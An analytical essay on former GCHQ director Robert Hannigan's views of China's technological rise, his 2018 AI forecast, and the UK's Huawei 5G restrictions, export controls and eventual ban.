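# Robert Hannigan on China, the West and competition in technology and AI

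## Early 2018 to September 2018: living with Chinese technological leadership

Robert Hannigan directed GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, from 2014 to 2017. Since leaving, he has written and spoken about how Western countries should handle China's rise in technology. He expects China to lead in many fields, including artificial intelligence (AI), and he wants Western governments to restrict and check Chinese technology instead of banning it outright. He already held much of this view in 2018, when he wrote an article for a Hong Kong newspaper and a column for the *Financial Times*, then gave evidence to a House of Lords committee.

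He came to the subject through government. He advised the prime minister on security from 2007 to 2010 and drew up Britain's first cyber security strategy, according to the *About* page of his website. At GCHQ he set up the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the agency that advises the public and companies. He explained why in January 2018, in evidence to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *National Security Capability Review* (2018). He told the members that most of the data, skills and money are in the wider economy, so a purely secret agency cannot protect them. He said the NCSC therefore had to work in both the secret and commercial worlds.

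Hannigan left GCHQ in April 2017 and went into business the same year. He became chairman of BlueVoyant International, part of a cyber security services company, and advised the consultancy McKinsey until 2021 and the insurer Hiscox until 2020. RUSI's *Robert Hannigan CMG*, a profile from the London defence institute where he is a fellow, lists him as BlueVoyant's European chairman and as Warden of Wadham College, Oxford. The BlueVoyant post gives him a commercial interest in supply-chain security, because companies that worry about their suppliers are likely customers. The *Articles* page of his website lists an article he published in October 2018 on how trusted vendors and suppliers were becoming companies' "greatest vulnerability". His commercial interest doesn't make his argument wrong, but readers of his 2018 statements could easily miss it, because the Hong Kong newspaper and the Lords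 transcript both identify him only by his government work.

### Supply chains, decoupling and export controls

The global IT supply chain is the web of companies in many countries that design, make and maintain computing and telecoms equipment, along with those companies' suppliers. In his Lords evidence, part of the Select Committee on International Relations' *UK foreign policy in changed world conditions* (2018), Hannigan said the chain "relies on trust", which criminals or governments can abuse quite easily. Even an airline passenger who does everything right online depends on the security of the airline, the broadband provider and firms the passenger has never heard of.

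*China's emerging role in the global semiconductor value chain* (Seamus Grimes and Debin Du, 2020) describes an "asymmetric and interdependent relationship" in which China is critical to semiconductor production, but the United States and other regions control the key inputs.

Decoupling means separating Western and Chinese technology, trade and supply chains, wholly or in part. A government can decouple as a buyer, by keeping out Chinese equipment, or as a seller, by using export controls to keep its own technology from China. Export controls are legal limits on what companies may sell abroad. In this dispute, they are mainly US limits on sales of chips and chip-making tools to China. Such controls work only if the buyer cannot get the technology elsewhere.

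In 2018 a US threat to withhold key semiconductors nearly crippled the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, which had nowhere else to buy them, as David Dodwell recounted in the South China Morning Post's *Keep calm and relax*. Dodwell concluded that many important technologies were still beyond China's scientists, and that China's leaders would now redouble their efforts to fix that. In December 2025 Mei Yonghong of the Chinese genomics company BGI argued, in a speech included in Pekingnology's *BGI's Mei Yonghong*, that US-led decoupling had exposed how much China still relied on Western tools, equipment and data.

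Hannigan has mostly considered China's technological leadership from the perspective of countries that buy its technology. At Oxford in November 2019, he said countries could either refuse Chinese components or accept them with oversight and regulation, according to the Centre for Technology and Global Affairs' *Former GCHQ Director Robert Hannigan Discusses East-West Technology Conflict*. His preference for oversight was already clear in early 2018.

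### Security standards need the country that makes the hardware

The Hong Kong article appeared shortly before a British trade event where Hannigan was due to speak in March 2018. The UK government's *Hong Kong to host technology festival for cutting-edge British businesses* had described the event as a showcase for British innovation and a way to build new trade links with Asia.

In *Why China and the West should work together on cybersecurity problems*, Hannigan argued that the internet is structurally insecure and that billions of new connected devices will make this worse unless they come with decent security by default. Insecure devices are themselves vulnerable, but he saw a larger danger in criminals using their processing power to harm other people. Security therefore has to be built in during design and manufacture, and China is the "key producer and, increasingly, designer" in the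 supply chain. He considered China pivotal to cyber security, whether or not the West trusts it, because of this role, its research and its big companies' worldwide investments. He wanted the West and China to develop standards together, with China leading the way in applying them. He offered as a model the British centre that examines equipment from the Chinese company Huawei.

The argument for a common standard works well for the threat Hannigan chose. A criminal network of hijacked cameras and routers is a nuisance in Shanghai as much as in London, and no government has much to gain from it. Espionage is a harder case because a government may benefit from the weakness that a common standard would remove. A shared interest in good engineering won't resolve that conflict.

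### The best technology as well as the most common

On 27 July 2018 the *Financial Times* published Hannigan's column "Wake up to the security risks in Chinese tech dominance". Its main claim, in the extract he reproduces on his site, is that the real challenge for the West this century is less that Chinese technology is everywhere than that "increasingly it is world leading". In other passages that Dodwell quoted, Hannigan wrote that the world economy was sitting on IT infrastructure manufactured in China, which by Dodwell's account he put at 90 per cent of the world's hardware. He argued that the West must not cut itself off from "the brilliance of Chinese technology" but needed "a mature assessment of the risks".

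The distinction presumably matters when a country refuses Chinese equipment. If the equipment is merely common, the country can pay for something as good from elsewhere. But if it is the best available, the country has to settle for something worse, and its companies then compete against firms in countries that didn't refuse it.

In 2018 it was much easier to show that Chinese technology was ubiquitous than that China led in technology. The 90 per cent figure reflects where the factories are and is weak evidence of who designs the valuable parts. ZTE had just come close to collapse because it could not get American chips. Dodwell, who admired Hannigan's column, thought China might need many decades to reach the frontier. He cited Liu Yadong, a Chinese newspaper editor, who had said in June that the large gap with developed countries "should be common knowledge". Dodwell also found the column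 more reassuring than its headline suggests, concluding that China's progress would become a security problem only if the West made it one.

Hannigan did say "increasingly", though, and he was right about the direction of change. Professor Carr told UK Parliament in 2026 that over a decade China had gone from copying to leading in many sectors. Chatham House's *Can the West recover from China's hi-tech knockout blow?* (2025) describes cutting-edge Chinese products at prices Western firms cannot match.

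### What he told the House of Lords

By 12 September 2018, Hannigan ranked China above Russia. When the Lords committee asked him about America's reliability and the shift of power to Asia, he focused on technology. He said China was becoming a world leader in a great many technologies and Britain was too distracted to give this enough attention. Britain, he argued, had to find "a way of living with that" and turn it to its advantage over the next fifty years.

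Lord Hannay, a member of the committee, noted that Britain's list of state threats included Russia but not China, while the American list included both. Sir Mark Lyall Grant, a former National Security Adviser giving evidence alongside Hannigan, replied that Russia was trying to undermine British democracy, whereas China spied for its own commercial benefit. Hannigan agreed. He described Russia as a declining power for the West to manage and contain, a "tactical, secondary" challenge that offered little opportunity. He called China "as much of an opportunity as a threat" and the big challenge of the century.

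Three months earlier, however, in a speech to a security trade conference in London, he had discussed the habits of North Korea and Iran and then called Russia the greater overall danger, because it was more sophisticated and was willing to be destructive. The Register covered the speech in *Russia appears to be 'live testing' cyber attacks* (2018). The two judgments concern different timescales. People who defend company networks need to know who might wreck them this year, while the peers had asked about long-term foreign policy.

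Hannigan complained to the peers that British policymakers had "veered between threat and opportunity" on China for ten years, sometimes going to extremes. *Matt Hancock speaking at the annual CBI Chinese dinner* is an example of the friendly extreme. In it, the minister hoped Britain would lead the world in AI and promised to share that leadership with China. Hannigan admitted that the right course was "genuinely difficult to work out", and blamed this partly on how Whitehall is organised. He said Treasury officials who deal with security mostly deal with its funding, while security officials treat economics as somebody else's subject. The two sides work together only to a small extent, in the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers. He called the lack of clear direction on China "a perfect example" of the result, and thought the US Treasury was far better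 at bringing security and economics together.

Lyall Grant had just given a more positive account. He said ministers at the National Security Council argued the security, prosperity and values cases on China and then struck a balance. Both men can be right, because ministers may have that argument every week and still decide badly if no official has worked out beforehand what harm a particular dependence on China would do.

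### The AI forecast

Hannigan made his best-known prediction from the session in reply to Lord Reid, who asked whether Britain was short of cyber skills because it lacked a large military like those that supply skilled people in China, America and Israel. Hannigan said AI was a separate matter from cyber skills. He said China had an ambitious and "hugely well-funded" plan to become a world leader in AI and related technologies by 2030 or perhaps earlier, "and it will get there". He credited central control, huge investment, very impressive people and a great education system "where it is needed", and said the military was not really the driver.

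He said *a* world leader, which is a weaker claim than first place, and he gave no measure for judging the forecast. He also left computing hardware out of his list of causes, which is a little surprising so soon after the ZTE case. Training large AI models takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, and a state with a plan, money and talent can still run short if other countries decline to sell them.

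He "worr[ied] a little" that Britain might stop attracting AI talent from abroad. The country still had a good reputation in AI, but its strength depended largely on bringing people in as well as training its own. He called public trust probably the biggest challenge for the British AI sector, because people have to believe that the algorithms used by government and companies rest on sound ethics, or "we will reject the technology". In February he had already told Burgess (2018), in *We need a global cyberwar treaty, says the former head of GCHQ*, that AI might need legislation to build privacy into algorithms.

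### The treaty that would not go anywhere

In that February interview, for *WIRED*, Hannigan told Burgess that governments "should be looking at some kind of arms control for cyberspace" and needed an international agreement on acceptable behaviour. In September he told the Lords that a global arms-control treaty was worth discussing "but it is not going to go anywhere". He saw no chance of one within ten years, and agreed when Lord Reid suggested that even ten years was hopelessly optimistic. He said the law of the sea had taken about thirty years to negotiate and was far simpler.

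Hannigan had already voiced nearly all of his September doubts in February, so his position changed less than it seems to have. He warned Burgess that relations between the major powers were too tense, and that a treaty which one side kept and the other ignored would leave matters "worse than ever". He also could not see who would police it. Chemical weapons have an international inspection body, but Western governments could not give a similar body for hacking the intelligence behind their accusations without compromising that intelligence. So he proposed starting with "small gestures", such as agreeing not to attack hospitals, global financial institutions or the internet's own infrastructure.

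By May he was putting the small steps first. "If you go immediately for the treaty, you'll end up just endlessly talking," he told Williams (2018) in *Robert Hannigan*, an interview for the *New Statesman*. He suggested that governments and industry begin with health, include East as well as West, and not insist on legally binding agreements where nobody could enforce them. In his September evidence he again preferred agreements by industry or sector, this time on the condition that somebody can monitor them "in some way". Over the seven months, his emphasis and his estimate of the timing changed. The bolder call for a treaty spread more widely, partly because his company, BlueVoyant, promoted the interview under the title *We Need A Global Cyberwar Treaty* (2018). He has kept some faith in practical cooperation, telling The Cipher Brief in a later interview that he had not given up hope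 and pointing to joint work on secure software design.

### One position or three?

Hannigan makes the same main argument in the article, the column and the evidence: China already makes the hardware and will increasingly lead in the technology, and the West has to accept this and use what China makes while managing the risk. None of the three contradicts the others outright, but the tone varies with the audience. He stressed cooperation and mutual benefit to readers in Hong Kong, on the eve of a British trade festival. He warned *Financial Times* readers about Chinese dominance and complained to the peers about British indecision.

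There is one real shift, over who has to act. In the spring Hannigan wanted China to help write the security standards and lead in applying them. In September he told the Lords that it was not a good time "to get anybody to sign up to any sort of norm", and he expected better basic security to come from regulation by governments and the European Union, from insurers, and from big companies making demands of their suppliers. He compared it to car safety, where drivers don't choose how many airbags they need. Western buyers can impose requirements of that sort on a Chinese manufacturer without Beijing's agreement, so his programme had become less dependent on goodwill. (He was advising an insurer at the time.)

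Such requirements deal with badly made products. They help less with a well-made product from a supplier whose government may one day be hostile, and the Lords evidence contains little on that problem. Hannigan told the peers that Britain needed to "get that management right", but gave them no rule for deciding which Chinese technology to accept.

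## December 2018 to 2019: the case against a blanket ban on Huawei

Within three months of Hannigan's evidence to the Lords, a dispute over Huawei pushed him to be more specific about which Chinese technology to accept. Huawei was the leading manufacturer of equipment for 5G, the new generation of mobile networks, according to Telecom Review's *UK Might Use Huawei's Equipment After All*. *US anti-Huawei campaign suffers a blow* (Beams, 2019), an article for a socialist news site, put Huawei's share of Europe's telecoms systems at about a third. The United States wanted its allies to keep the company out of 5G altogether.

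Washington's stated objection to Huawei was that Chinese law obliges the company to help its government gather intelligence, Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported. The Trump administration also expected 5G to connect factory robots and weapons as well as phones, and thought China would gain an enormous advantage if Huawei built the networks, according to CNAS's *Going it Alone* (2025). RUSI's *Huawei, Not All the Way* recounts that American officials threatened to stop sharing intelligence with countries that used Huawei in their 5G networks. Australia and New Zealand barred the company from 5G in 2018. In early December, BT announced that it was removing Huawei equipment from its 4G network, and news broke that Canada had arrested Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, at America's request.

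That week Hannigan told BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme that he worried about a growing "hysteria" over Chinese technology. SecurityWeek's *Under Fire Huawei Agrees to UK Security Demands* reported his remarks. He said British intelligence agencies had not reported a backdoor (a hidden way into a system) or any malicious intervention by Huawei, and had criticised the company for "incompetence rather than malice". But he said 5G was a different challenge, because it processes more data locally, which makes activity harder to monitor.

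### Core and edge

The core of a mobile network controls it, for example by recognising subscribers and directing their calls and data. The edge, which includes masts and antennas, connects users to the core. Governments and operators had long kept suppliers they distrusted at the edge. A hostile supplier there can still disrupt local service, but it has less access to users' data and less power over the whole network.

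British operators were making this distinction themselves. BT was removing Huawei from its core network, and Vodafone suspended purchases of Huawei equipment for its core in January 2019, according to the South China Morning Post's *Former British surveillance head says calls to freeze Chinese companies out of 5G telecoms*. A blanket ban goes much further, because it excludes a supplier from every part of a network for its nationality.

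### How the evaluation centre works

Britain also inspected Huawei's products. The evaluation centre that Hannigan had recommended to readers in Hong Kong opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010, under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owns and pays for it. The staff need the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and GCHQ leads the appointment of senior managers. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* notes that three recruits failed the vetting and had to leave.

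The centre examines Huawei products that British operators use or have ordered, if the NCSC considers them relevant to national security. The NCSC aims to have every such product evaluated at least once every two years. The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and completed 39 product evaluations that year, up from 27 in 2017.

An oversight board, set up in 2014, checks that the centre is competent and independent. In these years Ciaran Martin, the head of the NCSC, chaired it, with a senior Huawei executive as his deputy. Other members came from Huawei, government departments, BT and Vodafone. The board works by consensus, but GCHQ can make the final decision if members disagree. Each year the British government pays Ernst & Young accountants to check whether Huawei's headquarters has interfered with the centre, and they found no major concern in either year. The board reports to the National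 Security Adviser, who tells ministers whether the risks are under control. Martin reported to the director of GCHQ, a post Hannigan had held, so Hannigan was later defending a system he had helped to run.

The hardest part of the inspection is matching the code to the product. Programmers write source code, and a build process turns it into the binary, the program that runs on the equipment. The centre's staff read the source code, so they need to know that Huawei used that same code to build the binary in British networks. Huawei could not show them this. Its engineers found that their build process was not repeatable, and much joint work had produced a fixed version of just one product. British operators couldn't install that version because it depended on other components they did not have.

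The board's 2018 report also found that Huawei had too little control over some security-critical software from other companies. That software would lose its long-term support in 2020, while products containing it stayed in use. The board said it could give "only limited assurance" that Britain had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security.

The HCSEC Oversight Board reached the same verdict in March 2019, in harsher terms. Its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* describes "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering and no material progress on the previous year's problems. The centre had reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators, and some serious ones had survived into newer versions of the products. Huawei had promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improvement, which the board called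 "no more than a proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities". Ian Levy, the NCSC's technical director, told the BBC that Huawei's security was "very, very shoddy", according to Silicon UK's *NCSC Expert Calls Huawei Security 'Very, Very Shoddy'*.

The NCSC did not think Chinese state interference had caused the defects, which supports what Hannigan said about incompetence. But anyone who knows about an accidental flaw and can reach the equipment, including the Chinese state, may be able to read traffic or stop the network working. The NCSC still thought the centre was the best way to manage the risk, and took the discovery of so many faults as a sign that the system worked, although the centre had not made Huawei fix them.

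### The column of 12 February 2019

Hannigan made his full case in the *Financial Times* about six weeks before the board published its second warning. He wrote that people who wanted Chinese companies out of Western telecoms had "lumped together" worries about cyber espionage, the growth of China's technology sector and the direction of its foreign policy into one supposed cyber threat that only a blanket ban could meet. He thought their arguments were "short on technical understanding" of cyber security and of how 5G networks fit together.

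He then separated security from the trade war. President Trump had said that Meng's case might form part of a trade deal, and Hannigan thought this reinforced suspicions of a wider geopolitical campaign. He said that whether or not one sympathised with America's trade ambitions, they had "nothing to do with telephony or cyber" (Morris, 2019, *UK cyber intelligence expert condemns "hysteria" over Chinese tech*).

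His evidence came from Britain's years of inspecting Huawei's hardware, code and policies. He acknowledged that the NCSC had been blunt about Huawei's poor engineering, but said such failings were not unique to the company, which had promised to spend huge sums fixing them. "The key point", he wrote, was that the NCSC had "never found evidence of malicious Chinese state cyber activity through Huawei".

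Still, Hannigan pointed to attacks by Chinese state hackers on IT service providers, which run computer systems for other businesses. In December 2018 Britain and its allies had blamed China's Ministry of State Security for a long campaign of this kind by a group known as APT10, as set out in the UK government's *UK and allies reveal global scale of Chinese cyber campaign*. A service provider has access to its customers' networks, so hackers who get into one provider can reach many companies. Pompeo and Nielsen (2018), in *Chinese Actors Compromise Global Managed Service Providers*, said the hackers had reached clients in at least 12 countries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Managed Service Providers and technology companies* (2018) reports that the hackers compromised eight providers, including IBM and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, and more than 45 of their clients.

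One victim was Ericsson, the Swedish company that competes with Huawei to build mobile networks. Stubbs, Menn and Bing (2019), in *Inside the West's failed fight against China's 'Cloud Hopper' hackers*, reported that suspected Chinese spies hacked it five times between 2014 and 2017, on one occasion through its connection to Hewlett Packard Enterprise. Their investigation appeared after Hannigan's column, but it is probably the best illustration of his point. A country that banned Huawei might well buy from Ericsson instead, and Chinese hackers had already been inside Ericsson. (Breaking into a company is not the same as tampering with its products, of course.)

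Hannigan concluded that since these attacks "did not require the manipulation of Chinese sovereign companies such as Huawei", a ban based on "company national flags" was likely to be ineffective. The attacks show that a ban would leave other routes open, but closing one route could still be worthwhile if a hostile state might use it later. Alex Lo, in *The US is about to Balkanise the internet*, was therefore wrong to infer from Hannigan's conclusion that banning Huawei would make networks no safer at all.

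Instead of a ban, Hannigan proposed "sensible restrictions on exactly where foreign technology is deployed" and "a diversity of providers", to avoid any single point of failure "or potential leverage". He called it "nonsense" to say that any Chinese technology in any part of a 5G network was an unacceptable risk. He argued that European governments should "hold their nerve" and decide on technical grounds. Echoing his July 2018 column on China's technological lead, he wrote that China would be "a global tech power" and that the West should "start managing the risk now".

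Six days later the same newspaper reported that the NCSC had concluded it could mitigate the risk of using Huawei in 5G. John Hemmings of the Henry Jackson Society, a London think tank, suspected that the government had used the column to test public reaction, though he gave no evidence beyond the timing. In The National Interest's *The United States Needs a Plan to Compete with Huawei*, he objected that the centre Hannigan relied on had found Huawei breaking its promises to improve. The board's March report strengthened that objection, because the board could find no detailed plan behind the spending pledge for which Hannigan had given Huawei some credit.

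### Four risks, and which of them he answered

Hannigan was right that people debating Huawei were conflating different dangers. Four matter for judging his argument: spying through Huawei's equipment, hacking by other routes, legal pressure on Chinese companies to help their state, and threats to cut off supplies or support.

Hannigan had the most evidence on spying through equipment. Inspectors had spent years looking for problems and had found bad code but no sign of Chinese state activity. However, the centre could not prove that the code it read was the code running in British networks, and the oversight board's remit excluded equipment used abroad. FDD (2019), a hawkish Washington think tank, cited reports that Huawei servers at the African Union's headquarters had sent data to China every night for five years, and pointed to backdoors that Vodafone had found in Huawei software. The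 African Union denied the first story, and Vodafone and Huawei played down the second. Neither case contradicts Hannigan, who was describing what the NCSC had found.

Hemmings raised a different worry about spying. British officials had told him that data was always going to leak, and he thought the NCSC was putting preventing system failure ahead of protecting data. If so, an ally that shares secrets with Britain could reasonably want a stricter rule than Britain did.

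Hannigan's argument is most convincing on the threat of hacking by other routes. Martin made the same case using Russia as his example. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Stresses 5G's Challenges Outweigh China Threat*, he said that the most significant recent attack on British telecoms companies was suspected to be Russian, although their networks contained no Russian equipment. Better security across the whole network helps against any attacker, whoever made the equipment.

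American officials put more weight on China's legal power to compel companies to help its intelligence services. Under Article 7 of China's *National Intelligence Law* (2017), every organisation and citizen must "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and keep it secret. WITA's *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, an analysis from a Washington trade association, notes that the authorities may detain people who "obstruct" intelligence work, and that the law leaves unclear whether merely failing to help counts as obstruction. Huawei executives therefore could not safely assume that they could refuse.

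Hannigan's point about the lack of evidence does not answer the argument from Article 7, since the duty to help exists whether or not Beijing has called on it. His proposed restrictions partly answer it, by limiting what Huawei could deliver if Beijing asked for help. But the argument applies equally to every Chinese company, and a 2019 RUSI report observed that many systems will have a Chinese element somewhere, according to City AM's *Blanket bans 'not the answer' to Huawei question, report warns*. A government that treated Article 7 as decisive would therefore have to remove far more than Huawei's equipment.

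Hannigan recognised the danger of threats to cut off supply or support when he wrote of "potential leverage", but he wrote much less about it than about spying. Using several suppliers is a sensible precaution against such threats.

### What if Beijing changes its mind?

A clean record does not limit what a future government could do. Prospect's *Keep Huawei out* (2019) made this point through a series of "what ifs", including what would happen if Huawei's survival came to depend on working with the Chinese state. The article recalled that Britain had managed to turn off some of Saddam Hussein's command systems because a British company had installed them. According to a *Financial Times* report republished by Pearls and Irritations, American officials argued that Huawei could send out malicious software updates even if its equipment had been harmless until then.

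Hannigan's best reply is that limits on where equipment goes don't depend on anyone's good intentions. If Huawei is kept out of the sensitive parts of a network, a hostile order from Beijing achieves less. The oversight board also noted that most British operators had designed their networks so that attackers would struggle to reach vulnerable equipment.

Inspection is a weaker safeguard in this case. The NCSC believed that in an emergency it could direct Huawei to repair equipment already in Britain, but in a confrontation with China, Huawei might be unable or unwilling to obey. Examining code in 2018 also could not show what the Chinese government would want ten years later. Hannigan's argument therefore depended mainly on the restrictions, although he called the absence of evidence his key point.

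### Does 5G still have an edge?

Restricting where equipment goes works only if some parts of the network are much less sensitive than others. Australia's signals intelligence agency thought 5G had removed that difference. In *Director-General ASD speech to ASPI National Security Dinner*, its head, Mike Burgess (2018), said Australia had previously confined high-risk suppliers to the edge of the network, but that "the distinction between core and edge collapses in 5G networks". A threat anywhere would then be a threat to the whole network. After months of working with operators and suppliers to find a safe way to use high-risk equipment somewhere in 5G, the agency advised the government to exclude it completely.

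This is a serious difficulty for Hannigan, because Burgess was a technical official doing the job Hannigan used to do, so his view can't be put down to a lack of technical understanding. Hannigan had conceded part of the point on the BBC. The oversight board had also warned in July 2018 that the NCSC would need to revisit its assessment because of 5G and other changes in network design.

The NCSC answered that 5G is complicated but, in Martin's words, not magic, and that it doesn't overturn the basic principles of security. RUSI's *5G Cyber Security* later supported the British side, finding that core and edge functions "do remain technically distinct". On this view, a function that handles sensitive data is still a core function when an operator moves it to a local site, and the operator can still refuse to buy it from Huawei.

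*Britain Knows It's Selling Out Its National Security to Huawei* (2020), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, replied that sensitive functions were moving towards the edge of the network, and that the British government itself had identified some in every part of it. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Britain could restrict Huawei by function instead of location, as the NCSC's argument implies. But as more functions become sensitive, less is left for Huawei to supply, and the restrictions start to resemble the ban they were meant to avoid.

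### Dependence without spying

A supplier's government can also gain influence without touching the equipment. RUSI's *Committing to Huawei for 5G risks establishing a dependency* (2019) predicted that whenever ministers considered a policy Beijing disliked, they would have "in the back of their minds" the worry that it could threaten Britain's 5G network. Inspectors would find no evidence of this influence, because its effect would be that ministers quietly dropped a policy.

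China had used economic pressure before. John Strand, a telecoms analyst and noted Huawei hawk, told Meyer (2020) that Beijing stopped buying Norwegian salmon after the dissident Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Peace Prize, and had threatened Germany's car industry if Germany rejected Huawei. Strand took these as reasons not to depend on Chinese equipment. They also show that a ban would do little to stop such pressure, since China applied it through food and cars, and threatened Germany specifically to punish it if it refused Huawei.

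Hannigan proposed using several suppliers to limit the leverage any one of them could have. Alex Younger, then head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, made a similar point in February 2019, when he told reporters that it was "not inherently desirable" to rely on a monopoly supplier for national infrastructure. In one respect, banning Huawei would make it harder to use several suppliers, because there were few other large makers of mobile network equipment.

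But diversity reduces leverage only if the other suppliers can take over in time, and replacing equipment is slow and expensive. Deutsche Telekom estimated that a retroactive ban would cost billions of euros. Hannigan's principle therefore needed a numerical limit on how much of a network one supplier could provide. When Britain set that limit at 35 per cent in January 2020, GPPi asked how the government would decide which part of the population had to depend on Huawei.

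### Trust in supply chains

By autumn 2019 Hannigan was focusing less on Huawei itself. The University of Oxford advertised his 27 November talk with the argument that disputes over technology hid "a deeper problem of trust in the global IT supply chain". He asked what practical methods might build that trust, and whether the world would instead be "pulled between two competing operating systems".

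In the talk he compared the conflict with the Cold War and dwelt on how far China's growth had bound its economy to America's, according to the Centre for Technology and Global Affairs. He gave 5G as an example of a field where China had become technologically strong, and ended by asking the audience to consider how digital technology exposes individual citizens to conflicts between states. He was returning to what he had told the Lords about supply chains and trust. His February proposals suit a world without that trust, because a country limits where a supplier's equipment goes, and keeps other suppliers in business, when it isn't sure it can trust the supplier.

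## 2020: export controls and Britain's reversal on Huawei

Two months after Hannigan's Oxford talk, the British government adopted a policy very close to the one he had recommended. On 28 January 2020 it classed Huawei as a high-risk vendor, a supplier whose greater security risks require special limits. Operators had to keep such vendors out of the core of 5G networks and away from sensitive sites. They had until 2023 to reduce these vendors' share of the access network, at the edge, to no more than 35 per cent, according to the UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020). Any operator using a high-risk vendor also needed an NCSC-approved plan for reducing the risk, according to government evidence to UK Parliament.

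Hannigan had asked for limits on where foreign equipment could be used, for several suppliers and for decisions on technical grounds, and the January policy included all three. The NCSC also agreed with him that China had other routes of attack. It concluded that exploiting Huawei would not be China's "most effective" way to attack Britain, according to Express & Star's *Huawei risk can be mitigated, cyber security experts say* (2020). The agency thought Britain needed three suppliers, which in practice had to include Huawei, according to Prospect's *The origins of the Huawei conundrum*. None of this proves that Hannigan influenced ministers. The advice came from the agency he had set up, so he and its officials may simply have reasoned alike.

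The NCSC also openly distrusted Huawei. One of its five reasons for labelling Huawei high-risk was that Beijing could use the National Intelligence Law to order the company to harm Britain, according to the South China Morning Post's *British cybersecurity officials publicise distrust of Huawei as Boris Johnson gives 5G*.

Washington was not satisfied. Jackson (2020), in *UK approves restricted 5G role for China's Huawei*, reported that a US official said letting untrusted suppliers control any part of a 5G network could never be safe. Hannigan had called more or less the same claim nonsense a year earlier.

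In the Commons that day, Nick Thomas-Symonds, speaking for Labour, quoted Hannigan's view that decisions about providers should rest on "technical expertise and rational assessment of risk". He agreed, and said ministers should never be "held hostage by shifting transatlantic geopolitics". But he asked how durable the barrier between core and periphery would be in 5G, raising the Australian objection to Hannigan's approach. Dominic Raab, the foreign secretary, said later in the debate that the government could revise the 35 per cent cap (House of Commons, 2020).

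On 11 February, Hannigan responded to the decision. His website lists the response as "Risks of Huawei" but gives no summary.

BT told the UK Parliament that Huawei supplied about two-thirds of its 4G radio network. Huawei also supplied most of BT's early 5G equipment, because the new equipment was being installed on top of the old. BT therefore had to replace a lot of equipment to meet a 35 per cent cap. The government later estimated that the January restrictions alone would cost up to £1 billion and delay 5G by a year.

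### How the American rule worked

The policy lasted less than six months. It began to collapse when the US changed its export controls, a change the NCSC explained in a published analysis.

In May 2019 the United States had put Huawei on its Entity List, which limits a company's access to American technology. The listing did less damage than Washington intended. It usually covered a product only if more than 25 per cent of it was American, so Huawei could still buy many components. Huawei had also stockpiled parts, which gave it time to replace American chips with ones designed by its own subsidiary, HiSilicon. By December 2019 the evaluation centre was examining the altered products, and the NCSC thought it could cope.

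HiSilicon's designs were vulnerable, however, because most of the specialised software used to design modern chips, and most of the extremely precise machines used to make them, contain American technology. This is true even when the factory is outside the United States and the finished chip has no American parts.

On 15 May 2020 the US government used this weakness by amending its foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to some goods made abroad. The old test measured how much of a product was American. Under the amended rule, a factory needed a US licence to deliver a chip to Huawei if Huawei had been involved in the design and American tools had helped to make it, however little American technology was used. The NCSC did not expect Washington to grant licences for key products.

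The export controls also covered chips Huawei had already designed. As 5Gradar's *Special Huawei report* explains, a factory could not use even a chip's finished layout file if American technology had produced the file or was part of the manufacturing process. A foreign chip maker therefore had to build a production line free of American tools or stop making Huawei's chips.

### Why the NCSC could no longer vouch for the equipment

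The NCSC considered what Huawei could do next. Huawei said it would not break the American rule, and Britain would not have accepted equipment supplied in breach of it. Washington looked unlikely to relent. The NCSC distrusted both of the remaining ways Huawei could make new equipment.

The rule still allowed Huawei to buy general-purpose processors designed by other companies. But engineers normally choose the hardware at the start of a design, and fitting different chips into a finished product is "fraught with risk". The evaluation centre had spent years documenting Huawei's poor software engineering, so the NCSC had no confidence that the company could make the change safely. The United States could also easily extend the rule to cover general-purpose processors.

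Alternatively, Huawei and its partners could recreate the chip industry's design software and factory equipment without American technology. The NCSC thought this would normally take decades. If Huawei hurried, inspectors would have to examine both its products and the unknown tools used to make them, and the centre was already struggling to recruit enough skilled people. The NCSC said gaining confidence in the new equipment would be extremely hard and "may be impossible".

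The American rule also created a legal problem. The evaluation centre was part of Huawei's British company, which was on the Entity List, so the rule might stop Huawei from sending the centre the designs and binaries it needed for its inspections. The NCSC was trying to solve this by moving the centre into a separate company.

The NCSC made no claim to have caught Huawei spying. Its objection was to equipment Huawei had not yet built.

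### The ban and the slow removal

On 14 July 2020 Oliver Dowden, the digital secretary, told MPs that operators must stop buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and remove their existing equipment by the end of 2027. He said the January and July decisions together would cost up to £2 billion and cause a delay of two to three years, according to the House of Commons' *UK Telecommunications* (2020). The January decision accounted for £1 billion of that maximum. The ban on purchases added up to £500 million and another year, and removing existing equipment added hundreds of millions more. IET's *Operators must stop installing Huawei 5G kit from next September* reported that the government later set September 2021 as the date to stop installing new Huawei equipment.

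Britain was less strict about Huawei equipment in full-fibre broadband. Nokia was the only other large supplier, and the NCSC judged that relying on one company would be more dangerous than buying from Huawei for a short transitional period. This was Hannigan's argument for having several providers, and it outweighed serious doubts about Huawei's equipment.

The removal order became legally binding in October 2022, when the government sent it to 35 operators. It kept the 2027 deadline but gave operators until the end of 2023, 11 months longer than planned, to remove Huawei from the network core. A few operators had warned of outages if they had to move faster, according to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022).

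By March 2026, BT had removed Huawei completely from its 5G radio network and largely from 4G, according to its technology chief, Greg McCall, in The Mainstream's *BT CTO says Ericsson and Nokia stepped up after Huawei exit* (2026). BT had earlier estimated the cost at £500 million, as City AM's *BT boss says Huawei ban cost firm £500m* reported. Vodafone said it was on track, but with a plan that had already slowed. It could not add 5G to a site with older Huawei equipment until it had removed that equipment, and both jobs drew on the same budget, Data Center Dynamics' *Vodafone's UK rip and replace of Huawei kit going to plan* reported.

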